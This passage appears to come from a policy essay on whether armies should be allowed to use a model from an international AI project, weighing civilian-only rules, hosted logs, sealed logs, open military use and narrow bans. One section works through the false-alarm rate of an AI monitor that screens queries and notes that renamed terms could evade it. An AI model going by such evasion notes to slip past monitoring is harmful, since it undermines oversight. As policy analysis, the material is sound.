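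The main drawback of a civilian-only promise is that members could not detect or reverse a breach, so the promise would restrict the most law-abiding governments most. A general who believed that a rival's army was secretly using the model could not easily check, and would have a strong case for doing the same.

### Hosted access with logs

If the project hosted the model and recorded members' questions, it would have the same control over accounts as any other host. Members could also start with strict rules and relax them later, which would let them correct a mistake.

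The main drawback of letting defence ministries use a shared model is the risk to secrecy. A log of one ministry's questions about fuel, tides and hospital beds near a particular port might reveal a planned landing. Even a log that left out the text of the questions could show a sudden rise in activity before an operation. The same servers might hold several armies' questions, so foreign spies would try hard to get into them. In Belfield's partnership, American security agencies would guard the computers, so allied officers would have to trust the United States as well as worry about its enemies.

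A strict civilian-only rule changes whose secrets are at risk. Honest armies would send no questions, but reviewers would have to search the civilian ministries' questions for disguised military ones. An AI monitor of the kind Hadshar suggests could read everything and report only likely breaches. Suppose members ask a million questions a day, of which 100 are secretly military, and the monitor catches 90 per cent of those while wrongly flagging one civilian question in a thousand:

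- correct alarms: 100 × 0.9 = 90
- false alarms: 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Only about 8 per cent of the alarms would be correct. Human reviewers would read about 1,000 innocent questions a day, including some about tax investigations and trade negotiations. The monitor would probably miss an officer who called shells "parts".

Each member could instead keep its own logs sealed and open them only after a formal complaint. The project would store a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so the member could not rewrite the record later without detection. This would greatly reduce routine exposure. But somebody would need grounds for a complaint, and a government with military secrets in the log might accept a penalty rather than open it.

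### Military use open to every member

A project could drop the civilian-only limit and let all members' armed forces use the model on equal terms. They would then have less reason to hide how they used it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting access to AI without offering a supervised alternative pushes users towards unmonitored channels. That argument is about AI use in general, but it applies well to a defence ministry that can choose between a hosted model and an open-weight model on an isolated network. The project would also not have to decide whether a military hospital or a flood-relief unit counts as civilian.

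The main drawback of allowing military use is that the project would become a military supplier. Its rivals would have more reason to race against it, spy on it or attack its data centres. Some countries would also find it harder to join. For example, the International Center for Future Generations wants Switzerland as a founding member, but a neutral state might hesitate to pay for a model that helped other countries fight. Even on equal terms, a country with thousands of drones and a large intelligence service could do far more with the same model than a country with a small army, so smaller members would partly subsidise larger members' forces.

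### A ban on a few named uses

A narrower rule would let armies use the model but forbid a short list of uses, such as attacking people without a human decision. Armies would give up less, so governments would be more likely to accept the rule and keep it. The Pentagon worked under two such restrictions from Anthropic for about two years.

Members would need to agree on exact wording, such as whether a person must be involved in every decision to attack or must control it. An officer who has ten seconds to approve each target a program proposes is certainly involved in the decision, but it is much less clear that the officer controls it. If the rules left this open, each government could later adopt the reading that suited its weapons. India and its nuclear suppliers left a similar disagreement about peaceful explosions unresolved until India's 1974 test.

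The main drawback of banning only a few named uses is that all others are allowed, including most intelligence, planning and supply work. The ban would also be hard to check, because an inspector who watched a drone strike could not tell whether a person had approved it. A ban on autonomous killing would probably work better as a separate treaty covering all military AI than as a condition of using the project's model, because investigators would not have to prove which model an army had used.

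### Whether China could take part

The proposals differ on China's role. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine the United States and China jointly championing their consortium, and suggest Singapore as a site because it has good relations with both. Forethought leaves China out of the founding group because it assumes Washington would refuse to include it, but invites China to join later. It also leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join.

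Belfield considers a joint project between the United States and China "neither feasible nor desirable". Belfield argues that CERN and the International Space Station could include rivals because their work had few military uses, whereas leading AI models are strategic assets that a rival inside the project could steal. Belfield would still have the partnership offer China some reassurance. It could share edited results of its safety tests, for instance, and perhaps accept inspections like those in nuclear arms treaties.

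Leaving China out would make a civilian-only limit easier to agree on but would also remove much of the reason to enforce it. American, British and Japanese forces already cooperate closely, so their governments would have little to fear from each other's use of the model. China would most want the Pentagon kept away from it but would have no vote. If China were a member, China and the United States would both care a great deal about enforcement, but they would also be the two members least willing to let each other's inspectors into a military data centre.

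### What an imperfect limit could still do

Supporters of a civilian-only limit can reply that it can be useful even if it is not fully enforced. It might delay military use, expose it or make it shameful.

The easiest benefit of a civilian-only limit to defend is that it would delay military use. An army that could not openly use the shared model would have to obtain a copy secretly or make do with an open-weight model some months behind. Other members could use those months to improve their defences. With hosted access, the delay might recur with each new version because the army would have to gain access again. If members held the weights, the delay might last only until an official gave the army a copy.

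A civilian-only limit could also help expose military use, because a technician who found the shared model on an army network would then have a breach to report to a newspaper or the other members. The International Center for Future Generations includes whistleblower protections in its blueprint, and a project could require every member to offer them. These protections would work much better in countries with independent courts and newspapers, so the project would learn more about breaches by its more open members than by its secretive ones.

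Stigma is a less promising way to enforce a ban on all military use. Many people are horrified by the idea of a machine choosing whom to kill, and a government that used a shared model for this might face a serious political backlash. Few would feel the same about an army that used the model to schedule lorries or translate manuals. Violating a short list of forbidden uses could therefore attract more stigma than violating a general ban, although the list would restrain fewer activities.

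An imperfect limit can also do harm. Members might trust it too much and neglect to prepare for a rival that ignored it. They might also accuse one another wrongly, since a government cannot easily prove it has no secret copy of the model. An innocent government would have to choose between opening its military networks to inspectors and living with the suspicion.
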